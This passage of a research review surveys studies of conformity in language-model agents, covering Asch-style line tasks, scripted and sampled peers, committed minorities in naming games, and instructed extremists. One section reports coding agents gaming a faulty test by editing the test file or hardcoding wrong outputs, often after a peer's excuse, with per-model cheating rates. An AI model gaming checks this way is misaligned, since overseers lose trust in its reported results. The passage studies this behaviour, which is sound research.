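| Model | Task | Unnamed, no persona | Named, no persona | Named, agreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Symbols | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
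| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0.0% | 0.4% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Symbols | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Symbols | 0.0% | 39.2% | 85.8% |

Without a persona, naming the experiment had no effect on the two Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from no conformity to far more than Asch's subjects showed. Its conforming replies gave the correct answer and then the group's, so the conformity did not come from misjudging the lines. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models.

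### Recognition or instruction

gpt-oss-120B may have recognised the experiment and produced the behaviour that its training text describes. Bose also considers a simpler explanation, that the experiment's name works as an instruction. A prompt that mentions a "conformity experiment" comes close to telling the model to conform, and a model could follow that hint without any training on Asch's work.

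The results for gpt-oss-120B fit both explanations. Its conformity fell by about half on the symbols, which suggests that familiarity with the line task raised it, but the model still conformed in 39.2% of symbol trials, where there was little to remember. Simple recall of the published result is unlikely, because on the lines the model conformed more than twice as often as Asch's subjects. The results for Llama 3.3 70B are better evidence of memory. With the same name and the same agreeable persona, it conformed in 46.2% of trials on the lines and only 3.8% on the symbols. Difficulty may explain some of this, since the Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the symbols when they answered alone.

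Bose proposes two further experiments that could help separate the explanations. One would misname the task, for instance by telling the model that the conformity task is a study of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The other would leave out the name but keep other clues to the experiment. Mentioning Asch without using the word "conformity" would also help.

The zeros in the unnamed condition do not show that the models failed to recognise the experiment. Three lines and a group that is unanimously wrong are a strong clue, and a model could identify the test and still answer correctly. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) found references to psychological research or theory in 386 of 1,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B on tasks about illusions of time. This suggests that a model can readily bring psychology into its reasoning, but about half of the matching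 phrases were "cognitive load theory", and a model can mention a theory without recognising an experiment.

The personas raise the same question as the name. A sentence about valuing group harmony is close to an instruction to agree, so Bose treats the personas as prompt instructions rather than personality traits. In a companion experiment on returning favours, the agreeable persona always granted a costly request and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not a peer had done it a favour first.

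Bose lists other limits. All the models ran through one provider at a temperature of 0.7. Each version of the task used a single scenario, so the difference between lines and symbols may not extend to other familiar and invented content. The confidence intervals treat the 120 trials in each condition as independent, although they share items and seeds.

### Why one model can follow peers in one study and ignore them in another

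Llama 3.1 8B never followed the peers on the line task when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it abandoned 77.8% of its right answers when Hu and Qu showed it responses from six numbered people. Their prompts don't name an experiment either, so this result can't be a response to the name, which Bose suggests may explain some of the conformity in earlier benchmarks.

Task difficulty is a more plausible reason. In Bose's benchmark, at least one reply gives the correct line's length as "15 units", so the model may only have had to compare numbers. The anchoring results also support this explanation. An irrelevant number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's typical estimate when the model could recall the fact. When the question was about an invented quantity, the model roughly repeated the number, which was the only information it had. A model may similarly rely on peers' answers only when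 the right answer is not obvious.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* shows how much Asch's line task can vary once researchers turn it into text. It draws the lines as rows of equals signs, which are hard for small models to compare. Models with up to four billion parameters solved 48% of these items alone, and those with at least 27 billion solved 96%. Five of the 12 models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, conformed more often on this task than Asch's subjects did. The prompt described the task as part of a visual perception study, which is somewhere between the named and unnamed conditions in PsyAgentBench.

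### A repeatable stimulus can still be misread

The confederates in PsyAgentBench behaved identically in the named and unnamed conditions, so peer-behaviour variance was zero in both. For gpt-oss-120B on the line task, the 95% confidence intervals were 0% to 3.1% in the unnamed condition and 75.6% to 88.9% in the named one. More trials would narrow these intervals, which are already fairly precise, but wouldn't show whether the result in the named condition is a response to the peers, a memory of Asch or obedience to the word "conformity".

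The chance of conforming can be written as p(a, s, c), where a is the answer in the text, s is the speaker and c is everything else in the prompt. A single script fixes all three, so it gives a good estimate of p at only one point. Measuring the speaker's effect requires changing s while keeping a and c the same, as Hu and Qu did. Bose changed c and kept the peers the same. Removing the variance in the peers' behaviour makes these comparisons more precise, but researchers still need to make them.

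### Controls for scripted and sampled peers

Hu and Qu recommend that every conformity study report the rate for a plain re-ask, the rate without a speaker, the rate with peers and the difference between the last two. Combining their controls with those from PsyAgentBench gives a fuller set:

| Control | Rival explanation it tests | Would sampled peers share the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again and add nothing | The model changes its answer anyway | Yes |
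| Add neutral text | Any extra text disrupts the answer | Yes, especially if the peers write at length |
| Give the answer without a speaker | The answer itself is persuasive | Yes |
| Repeat one line, or add speakers | Repetition looks like a majority | Yes |
| Have the peers give the right answer | The model changes even when peers agree with it | Yes, though sampled groups often include such cases |
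| Name, omit or misname the experiment | The name acts as an instruction | Yes, if the prompt contains the name |
| Use invented content | The model remembers a famous task | Yes, if the task is famous |

The first control matters even when the answer is a number. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) places a percentage in the model's own earlier turn, then either shows the model another participant's estimate or only asks it to reconsider. The request to reconsider measures how far the estimate drifts without peers. The study also presents the same peer estimate in a seven-word and a 21-word sentence to test whether length alone changes the response.

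Researchers can also separate seeing a wrong answer from yielding to it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses questions that depend on an unstated linking fact, such as France for a question connecting the Eiffel Tower to the euro, and looks for that fact in the model's internal activity. In agents that yielded to the majority, the link behind the peers' wrong answer appeared well above a control level, scoring 0.40 in Qwen3.5 4B. The score was 0.02 when one peer merely mentioned the wrong answer and the agent kept its own, and 0.16 when the agent resisted the full majority. Seeing the answer under pressure therefore explains some of the difference, but probably not all.

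Scripted studies should also record refusals separately from unreadable answers. In a PsyAgentBench experiment on favouritism between groups, gpt-oss-120B refused up to 23.8% of the time. The software at first counted these refusals as unreadable because they contained curly apostrophes. Dropping such replies from a conformity study could remove the cases where the model objected to the set-up.

Sampling the peers would not solve most of these problems. *LLMs Trust Their Own* argues that a subject can't distinguish a live peer's answer from a scripted one, because both reach it as text. This is true when the words are the same, and a sampled "B" can then change a model's answer even with no speaker attached. Sampled peers often give reasons as well, so a no-speaker control would have to keep the reasons and remove only the names. One advantage of sampled peers is that they would seldom agree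 on an obviously wrong answer, so a model would be less likely to recognize the Asch experiment, unless the prompt named it.

### Population collapse

PsyAgentBench also reports a problem that is worse for sampled peers. Bose tried to reproduce the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences. Each agent stated a preference and estimated the percentage of others who shared it, and Bose compared the estimate with the actual percentage. The "others" were repeated samples from the same model, and nearly all of them gave the same answer.

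Suppose that 95 of 100 samples prefer tea and each estimates that 75% of the others do. The model seems to underestimate agreement by 20 points, although 75% might be a sensible estimate for people. Bose found underestimates in every condition, ranging from 3.8 to 18.5 points, which is the opposite of the human effect. The preprint attributes them to the uniformity of the samples, which it calls "population collapse".

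Unlike scripted conformity experiments, experiments with sampled peers have results that depend on how other copies of the model answer. If all the peers come from one model, the subject will mostly see groups that agree, and its average conformity rate will describe how it behaves among copies of that model. Bose suggests using an outside population for comparison. The equivalent for sampled peers is to draw the answers from the people or mixture of models that the subject would meet in use, although different models also share many errors.

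## Scripted agents placed among live agents

Researchers can also script one or a few agents and let the rest act freely. As in Asch's experiments, the confederates' behaviour is decided in advance, but the subjects can ignore a message, reply to it or pass it on, as well as give an answer. Some of these experiments put a single confederate on a small team, and others put a stubborn minority into a population of dozens or thousands.

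### A confederate on a coding team

Ozer and colleagues used a confederate that admitted to cheating, reported honestly or stayed silent. They ran 420 teams, each with three live copies of the same model, for 1,260 live agents across seven models. Every live agent had to write a short function that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. In one task, the function had to recognise leap years, but the fifth test wrongly expected 1900 to be one. An agent could pass all five tests only by editing the test file or by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that case, and the researchers counted both as cheating. They told each agent that three earlier attempts had failed, and instructed it to work alone and not discuss its task.

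The agents took turns, one action at a time. Once all three had run their tests, the confederate posted one of two messages in the team chat or, in a third condition, posted nothing. In one message it wrote that its own fifth test was wrong too, that it had hardcoded the expected value, and that "Everyone does it with these broken suites." In the other it wrote that it had followed the specification, left the test failing and explained this in its report.

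When the confederate was silent, 62.9% of the live agents cheated, compared with 66.2% when it admitted cheating and 55.7% when it reported honestly. Ozer and colleagues also compare the odds of cheating (the chance that an agent cheats divided by the chance that it doesn't) among agents of the same model on the same task. The admission roughly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.46), and the honest message cut them by about two thirds (odds ratio 0.35, interval 0.17 to 0.60). These effects look much larger than the differences of 3 and 7 percentage points because models that always or never cheat count toward the percentages but don't affect these odds ratios.

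| Model | Cheated, silent peer | Cheated, honest peer | Cheated, cheating peer | Read the message | Passed the faulty test on the first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 87.5% | 67.8% |
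| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86.1% |

Most of the effect comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The published rates imply that 47 of its 60 agents cheated beside a silent peer, 59 beside one that admitted cheating and 27 beside an honest one. For the other six models combined, the counts were 217, 219 and 207 out of 360. Qwen3.7-Plus also cheated more after the admission, but not significantly, and Kimi K3 cheated slightly less. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an admission can spread cheating, but it only weakly supports the claim that this usually happens.

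In another 60 teams, the three live agents came from different companies. The cheating rate was 60.0% with a silent peer, 65.0% with an honest one and 71.7% with a cheating one. Ozer and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive because each condition had only 20 teams.

Each message could also have influenced the agents in several ways. The admission described an act, explained how to do it and offered an excuse. The honest message showed that an agent could leave the test failing and say so, which some agents may not have realised. A single pair of texts can't show which of these mattered.

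Fixed wording makes the peer's excuse easier to trace. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice in their own words after the peer admitted cheating, compared with 3.4% beside a silent peer. For DeepSeek, 21 of 59 cheaters (35.6%) did so after the admission, compared with 1 of 47 (2.1%) beside a silent peer. These groups are not strictly comparable, because the admission seems to have led about 12 DeepSeek agents to cheat that otherwise would not have, and they may have been the most likely to repeat the excuse. But even if all 12 repeated it, so did nine of the other 47, so some agents that would have cheated anyway probably also adopted the peer's excuse.

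### What the fixed message left open

Ozer and colleagues scripted the confederate's message but did not control whether the live agents read it. The live agents saw only a one-line notice of a new message and had to open the chat to read it. No GPT-5.6 Sol agent opened it, because these agents submitted their work as soon as their tests passed. Across the other six models, about 92% of agents read the message.

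GPT-5.6 Sol's constant 100% therefore can't show how it would respond to a peer's message. The two Claude models' rates were also constant, but more than 90% of their agents read the message, and none cheated. Most also mentioned the peer's cheating in their final reports, which is much better evidence that they resisted the peer's influence.

Whether the Claude agents read the message depended on when the notice arrived. In a first pilot, none of 36 agents from the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol read it, because the notice arrived after they had decided to submit. When the researchers instead attached the notice to test results that the agents had not yet seen, the Claude agents nearly always opened the chat, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Without this change, the Claude models would have shown the same 0% cheating rate, and readers could have mistaken it for resistance to a message that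 the agents had not seen.

Most GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 agents also passed the faulty test on their first run, so they had written the expected wrong answer into their code before the confederate wrote anything. Ozer and colleagues conclude that the peer affected only models that were still deciding. This fits GPT-5.6 Sol, and to some extent Kimi K3, but it doesn't explain Gemini 3.6 Flash. Only 3.3% of its agents had passed the faulty test before the message arrived, and nearly all its agents read the message, yet almost all of them cheated even when the peer had been honest.

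The live agents could also have influenced one another, but only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything, for a total of 68 messages. Ozer and colleagues looked for contagion among the DeepSeek agents, which posted the most. Of those that read a post from another live agent, 30 of 46 cheated (65%), compared with 15 of 25 that did not read one (60%). The standard error of that difference is about 12 points, so the comparison could miss a large effect. It was also not randomised, because the agents chose what to post and what to read. Because the live agents posted so little, the differences between conditions must come almost entirely from the confederate's message and not from live agents repeating it to one another.

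The scripted confession was unusual. Most live agents cheated, but hardly any told their teammates. Most of their posts pointed out the faulty test, and only a few described a workaround. But the confederate confessed in every team of the cheating condition. Suppose one in 50 teams made up entirely of live agents heard such a confession. With an effect of 3.3 points per confession, the average cheating rate would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

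That frequency is specific to this set-up, though, where the instructions forbade agents to discuss their tasks. Telling a team that a human auditor reviewed the chat raised the share of agents who posted from 3.2% to 6.3%. Agents can communicate far more in other settings. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 per agent.

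### A stubborn minority in a population

In larger groups, researchers usually include a minority of committed agents, which give the same answer whatever the other agents do. A common setting is the naming game, a model of how groups settle on arbitrary conventions such as words or greetings. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this game with live language models, mostly in populations of 24.

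At each step, the software picks two agents at random. Each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Every agent remembers its last few interactions (usually five), but nothing in the prompt indicates that it belongs to a population. Agents therefore have no reason to seek agreement across the whole group. Even so, in three of the four models tested, the population settled on a single name within 15 rounds, each consisting of as many interactions as there are agents.

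Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn these conventions. They started from a population in which every agent remembered only one of two names, and added committed agents that always chose the other. The whole population switched when the share of committed agents was above a threshold, called the critical mass, and stayed mixed when it was below.

A simplified example shows why such a threshold can exist. Suppose an agent adopts the new name once at least three of its last five partners have used it. If 10% of its partners are committed agents, this happens about 0.9% of the time. At 25%, it happens about 10% of the time. Each agent that switches then uses the new name with its own partners, which can lead more agents to switch.

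The critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, which was one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B. The critical mass also depended on which name was already established. After interacting for a while, models favoured some names over others, even when a model with no memory chose between them evenly, and replacing a favoured name took more committed agents.

Llama 3.1 70B abandoned its less favoured name even with no committed agents. A researcher who had run only populations with a committed minority would have credited the minority with that change. Passaro and colleagues found the same in 15 of their conditions and left those conditions out of their plots because there was no stable convention to overturn. A run with no committed agents serves as a control here, as asking the question again without peers does in a single-prompt experiment.

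### Why one run is not enough

Fixing the minority's behavior makes its effect easier to isolate. Committed agents ignore their partners, so they influence the majority without being influenced by it, which avoids Manski's reflection problem. Researchers can then vary the number of committed agents and hold everything else constant.

Two runs with the same committed minority can still end differently, because the software pairs agents at random and the live models in the majority sample their answers. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect tipping* that this randomness matters most in small populations, where the agents' memories overlap heavily and a few chance meetings can send the whole group one way. Above a certain population size, which depends on the model and the names, the critical mass stabilizes.

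Because the agents in a run influence one another, even a run with 10,000 agents counts as one outcome, and researchers have to repeat it to estimate the chance that the population switches. Passaro and colleagues did 200 runs at each share of committed agents and defined the critical mass as the smallest share at which the population switched in at least half of the runs. The standard error of an estimated probability near one half is 3.5 percentage points with 200 runs and 16 with ten.

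Errors in the estimated probability of a switch affect the estimated critical mass less when the threshold is sharp. Suppose the probability rises from 10% to 90% as the committed share grows by four percentage points. An error of 3.5 points in the probability then shifts the estimated critical mass by less than 0.2 points, and an error of 16 points shifts it by 0.8. If the same rise took 40 points, these shifts would be ten times larger.

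Running thousands of live models so many times would be very expensive, so Passaro and colleagues used tables of probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models. The tables give the chance that a model picks each name for every possible memory, and a simulated agent draws its choices from these probabilities. The researchers say these simulations closely match ones with live models, but the tables cover only this game and two names at a time.

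### Where the committed agents sit and what they promote

The tables allowed Passaro and colleagues to place committed agents at different points in a network of 10,000 agents. In a network with a few highly connected agents, or hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they occupied random positions, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions.

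| Setting | Committed share needed to overturn a convention |
|---|---|
| Experiment with groups of people | 25% |
| Theoretical models | 10% to 40% |
| Ashery and colleagues, live models that can all meet | 2% to 67% |
| Passaro and colleagues, committed agents in the hubs | 3% (median) |
| Passaro and colleagues, placed at random | 16% (median) |
| Passaro and colleagues, in the least connected positions | 35% (median) |

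Results varied widely around the medians. In 27 conditions, overturning the convention took at least 95% of the population. The effect of network type also differed between models. With random placement, populations of GPT-4o and Phi-4 were easier to overturn on sparse networks than when everyone could meet, while populations of Llama 3.1 70B were harder to overturn on sparse networks when the model's favoured name was established.

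Flint and colleagues compared every pair of eight names for emotions, using a mathematical approximation of a large population. In populations of a distilled DeepSeek model, a committed group making up 3% of the population could replace one of these names with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. A model therefore has no single critical mass, just as it has no single conformity rate.

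Committed agents did not always do best by promoting the same name throughout. In one Qwen population with three names available, a direct attack needed 17% of the agents, but a group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third name, which unsettled the established one, and then switching to its real target. If the group switched too late, the population settled on the third name instead. Such opportunities occurred in fewer than one in five of the transitions studied. Still, an experiment with a minority that never changes its message may overestimate how many agents a flexible attacker would need.

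### Overturning a convention or preventing agreement

Committed agents had a different effect in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, which measures belief instead of naming. Each simulated agent holds a credence, its stated probability that a claim is true, and updates it after hearing from a random neighbour. The update rules come from measurements of eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The committed agents return to a credence of 0.95 after every round.

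Raising the share of stubborn agents from zero to 10% of 10,000 agents moved the average credence by at most 0.15, but had a much larger effect on agreement. The study counts a run as ending in consensus if the standard deviation of the final credences is below 0.12. The share of such runs fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for Qwen2.5 3B, from 100% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and only from 100% to 83.3% for Gemma 3 4B. The study concludes that stubborn agents divide a population instead of bringing it over to their view.

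Some of this may be arithmetic. Suppose 90% of a population agrees on a credence of 0.4 while 10% stays at 0.95. If the standard deviation covers everyone, it is 0.3 × 0.55, or 0.165, so the run doesn't count as a consensus even though all the ordinary agents agree. The committed agents alone also raise the average by 0.055. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Llama's populations also lost consensus on a true claim, where ordinary agents' credences tend to stay high, close to those of the committed agents. Reporting the mean and spread of the ordinary agents separately would show how much of the effect is arithmetic.

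The difference from the naming game is also smaller than it seems. A committed minority of 10% is below the median critical mass that Passaro and colleagues found with random placement, so many of their populations would not have switched at that share either. The simulations of belief also lasted only 30 rounds. Agents in the naming game earn points for matching their partners, so they have a reason to switch once enough others have, while agents that report a credence gain nothing by agreeing. Whether a committed minority converts the other agents or only hinders them probably depends on that reward as much as on the models.

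### Agents that only have instructions

A committed agent in the naming game doesn't need a language model, because a line of code can return the same name every time. An instructed peer, which is a live model told to hold a position, can argue and reply, but it may also abandon the position or never express it.

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) documented this in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* with GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model. They gave each agent a nationality and had groups of five discuss international relations. Each agent answered a survey question privately before and after discussing it. The researchers removed agents whose first answers did not fit their nationality, so all the remaining agents started in character.

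Many agents drifted from where they started. In debates, they claimed a different nationality in 3.12% of messages, and 15.59% of final private opinions matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything anyone had said. Both figures were lower, at 0.26% and 8.85%, when the agents were told to collaborate instead of debate, so instructions to stand firm did not help. Even in groups whose five members had all privately agreed at the start, 29% of agents gave a different answer after a debate. A peer with another view can hardly have persuaded them, so some of the drift must come from the model itself or from the length of the conversation.

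Newer models can also fail to voice an assigned belief. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), groups of 20 agents discussed a policy that 16 of them had been prompted to oppose privately. Between 64% and 94% of these opponents, depending on the model, did not oppose it in public. Their prompts also included statements that others seemed to support the policy and that the agent wanted to fit in. When YS removed both statements, the range was still 52% to 92%. The measure counts neutral remarks as conformity, so some of these agents may have been noncommittal. Either way, a subject placed in one of these groups would hear far fewer objections than the 16 a researcher might expect.

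YS then added a scripted message to the live discussion, in which someone admits to serious concerns and asks whether anyone else shares them. A cascade, defined as a rise in open opposition of more than 30 percentage points, followed in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o and in none for Kimi-K2.7. The wording made a great difference to some models. For Llama 3.3 70B, cascades followed in 9% of scenarios with this message, 47% when the speaker instead claimed that several people had privately expressed the same concerns, and 36% when the speaker cited an anonymous poll in which 80% were opposed. The first message alone would have suggested that Llama's false consensus was nearly unbreakable.

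In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents much stricter instructions. They placed a few extremists among 104 agents and told the extremists never to change their views. The prompt also set the extremists' ratings on a seven-point scale, but the model wrote their arguments and replies. Because these ratings are fixed, they can't show whether an extremist softened its position in conversation, as some of Baltaji and colleagues' agents did. A researcher would have to read or score the messages to find out.

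In a simulated financial crisis, a single extremist moved the average rating 2.80 points towards the extreme, while ten moved it 2.83. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that even one extremist has a strong influence. But they compare the final ratings with a single survey from before the agents interacted, so the shift includes any change that would have happened in a discussion without extremists. Since ten extremists produced almost the same shift as one, the extremists may have caused little of it. Running the discussion with no extremists would test this.

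Their repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, has such a control. GPT-5.5 populations cooperated 83.0% of the time with extremists who always betray, and 95.4% without them. If there were five extremists, the default, their own betrayals account for about 4.6 points of that drop. The other eight points or so come from ordinary agents cooperating less, which is better evidence of influence than the ratings in the financial crisis.

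Chen and colleagues also compared models in a simulated election. The average shift was between 2.78 and 2.89 points for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but only 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model played both the extremists and everyone else in each population, so Claude's smaller shift could be because its ordinary agents were harder to persuade or because its extremists argued less persuasively. If the extremists' messages had been a fixed text, every model would have read the same arguments. To separate the two explanations with instructed peers, the researchers would need to put Claude's extremists among GPT-5.5's ordinary agents and GPT-5.5's extremists among Claude's.

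## Peers sampled from models and from people

Researchers can also let the peers produce their own answers, most simply by putting a question to several models separately and then showing each one what the others said. Hao and colleagues did this with five copies of GPT-4o, which disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Eight of these had no second-round data, which left 1,040 questions with five agents each, or 5,200 cases.

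### Asking again without peers

Each agent then answered again under three conditions, in separate calls that started from its first answer. In the self-reflection condition, the prompt included only that answer and asked the agent to reconsider. The other two conditions added the four other agents' recorded first answers, either alone or with their reasoning.

| What the agent saw before answering again | Changed its answer | Accuracy on disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority vote, all questions |
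|---|---|---|---|
| Its own first answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| The peers' answers as well | 46.8% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| The peers' answers and reasoning as well | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

Since 37.0% of answers changed without any peers, the 46.8% figure greatly overstates the peers' influence. Hao and colleagues therefore count an agent as conforming only if it kept its answer in the self-reflection condition but switched to a peer's answer when it saw what the peers had said. Agents conformed in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases where they kept their answer on reflection.

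This test is stricter than comparing two totals, but a single control call can't show that an agent is stable. Suppose an agent ignores its peers and chooses between two options by coin toss every time. It repeats its first answer in half of the control calls. In half of those cases, it gives the other option when it sees the peers' answers. At least one peer must have given that option, or the copies would not have disagreed. The agent therefore has a measured conformity rate of 50%, even though its peers had no influence on it.

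Real agents answer more consistently than a coin flip, but the five agents still disagreed on 21% of the questions, even though they were copies of one model with identical prompts and a temperature of 0, which should remove most randomness. A peer's answer in this design is often one the subject might have given itself. Hao and colleagues point out the opposite error, that one control call can miss conformity in an agent whose answers vary. Several control calls per agent would reduce both errors.

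The wording of the control also affects how often agents change their answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

### What the peers had to offer

Of the 960 switches to a peer's answer, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A scripted majority that was always wrong could not have produced the 349 corrections.

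An agent can take the right answer from its peers only if at least one of them has it. Of the 1,811 stable agents that began with a wrong answer, 49.2% had no correct peer and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. The 349 corrections amount to 19.3% of all 1,811 agents, about the same as the 20.1% of initially right agents that a peer misled. Among the 920 agents with at least one correct peer, the correction rate was 37.9%.

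Agents that began with the right answer also tended to have more peers who agreed with them, which made them less likely to change their answers. After adjusting for this, Hao and colleagues found a correction rate of 33.1% and a harmful rate of 24.4%. Qu and colleagues, who used scripted peers, concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Both results may be true, because when copies of one model disagree and one of them is right, the model can sometimes reach the right answer on its own, so a wrong agent may need little persuasion. Qu and colleagues supplied the right answer whether or not the model could have found it.

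The same problem affects a figure in *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a more efficient way to run debates between agents. In live debates on school maths problems, at most 17% of agent pairs involved a change from a wrong answer to a right one. The paper calls the remaining pairs non-beneficial, but they include every agent that began right and stayed right. If agents get 85% of the questions right alone, corrections can't exceed 15%, however useful the debate is.

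Sampled peers also give a fairer test of instructions that tell a model to resist its peers. Hao and colleagues told agents not to change an answer merely because others had chosen differently. In the 20% of cases where agents were most likely to follow their peers, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, but corrections fell by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not detectably change. If the peers had all been wrong, the same instruction could hardly have done harm, because following them would never have corrected an answer.

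### Repeating the design with newer models

Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer models. The right-hand column for these models follows from the published counts:

| Model | Disputed questions, out of 4,900 | Changed without peers | Stable agents that adopted a peer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,048 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% |

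Qwen3-Plus changed its answer more often without peers (74.1%) than with them (47.8%). Subtracting the first rate from the second gives a negative peer effect, even though many of its agents adopted a peer's answer. The peers seem to have kept some agents from changing their first answers while leading others to change theirs.

Corrections and harmful changes were almost equally common in both newer models, at 39 and 37 for Qwen3-Plus and 40 and 39 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The intervals around these figures are wide, so there is strong evidence that corrections were more common than harmful changes only for GPT-4o.

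The three conformity rates also come from different questions, because each model was tested on the questions where its own copies disagreed. A model that always gives the same answer can't be tested this way. Copies of Llama 3 8B disagreed on only 67 of the 4,900 questions, and the researchers dropped that model from the study.

### Why an average group does not give the average result

Hao and colleagues also ran an experiment with scripted peers, so the two designs can be compared. They took 250 questions that an agent had consistently answered wrong and fixed how many of its four peers were right. Accuracy rose from 5.6% with no correct peers to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

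Suppose half the groups in some real system have one correct peer and half have three. The average group then has two correct peers, but the average accuracy is

(14.0% + 89.2%) ÷ 2 = 51.6%

and not the 61.2% that the researchers measured with two. The average group would give the average result if each extra correct peer added the same amount to accuracy. In fact, the first added 8 points, the second 47 and the third 28. A researcher who scripts one typical group will therefore usually get a different answer from one who samples many groups.

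The scripted results can be reweighted by natural frequencies in the same way. Among agents that began stably wrong, 49.2% had no correct peer, 39.5% had one or two, and 11.3% had three or four. If every correct majority is counted as three correct peers, the scripted results predict an average accuracy between 18% (if all of the middle group had one correct peer) and 37% (if they all had two). With the recorded peers, at least 19.3% of these agents ended up right. This is within the predicted range, but the range is too wide for this to be a demanding check.

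Groups with the same number of correct peers can also differ in how many peers agree with the subject's first answer. In the scripted groups with zero or one correct peer, no peer agreed with it. In 270 of the 920 recorded groups with a correct peer, the other three all agreed with it. Reweighting gives the right average only if the researcher sorts groups by everything the subject responds to, including how many peers agree with it.

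### Peers disagree on particular questions

The question also contributes to the problem. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o four scripted peers, three giving the same wrong answer and one giving the right one. In the 14,055 cases where GPT-4o had begun with the right answer, it abandoned that answer 5.1% of the time.

The recorded groups included 238 cases in which a stable, initially correct agent had one peer on its side and three against. The agent adopted a wrong peer's answer in 41.6% of them, about eight times the scripted rate. This happened even though the three recorded opponents did not always agree, which should have made them less persuasive.

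The figures probably differ because copies of a model split three to one against the right answer on questions where the model is unsure. The script imposed the same split on thousands of questions that the model found easy. Both figures are correct, but multiplying the scripted 5.1% by how often such splits occur naturally would greatly underestimate how many right answers a group of copies loses.

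### Whether the subject can see its first answer

Researchers who use recorded peers still have to make other choices, such as whether to remind the subject of its first answer. Hao and colleagues, like many others, did remind it, and *Silent Dissent* found that this reminder can have a very large effect. In its main experiments, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer to a question that the subject had just answered correctly. In one variation, the researchers replaced the subject's first answer with the words "(answer submitted)". In another, the subject did not answer until after the peers had spoken.

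| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Gave in, no first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Qwen3.5 4B went from the most resistant of the four models to the most conformist, even with the same questions and peers. Llama 3.1 8B moved in the opposite direction. The comparison was exploratory, but an 81-point difference is hard to dismiss, and it may explain part of the disagreement between studies of the same model.

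The same paper includes a small experiment with live peers. Three copies of each model debated up to 400 facts, including 200 that the model was known to know, over three rounds. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent began with the right answer and then gave a peer's wrong one. They analysed a model only if it had at least 20 such cases on the known facts. Only Llama met this threshold, with 29 cases from 22 facts. The other three models had six, three and two.

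If the Llama debates covered all 200 known facts, the 29 agents who gave in were about 5% of the 600 taking part, compared with the 90% who gave in to scripted peers. Most of that gap probably exists because live copies rarely contradict a right answer about something the model knows, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive they are when they do.

The researchers then searched the 29 agents' internal activity for the linking fact behind their original answer, as they had done with scripted peers. They found it, with a score of 0.20 compared with 0.03 under scripted pressure. This shows that a trace of this fact can survive in Llama when the peers are live, but it isn't evidence about the other three models. The scores also don't show that live peers leave more of the trace, because the prompts, the peers and the kinds of agents that gave in all differed.

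### What live peers add

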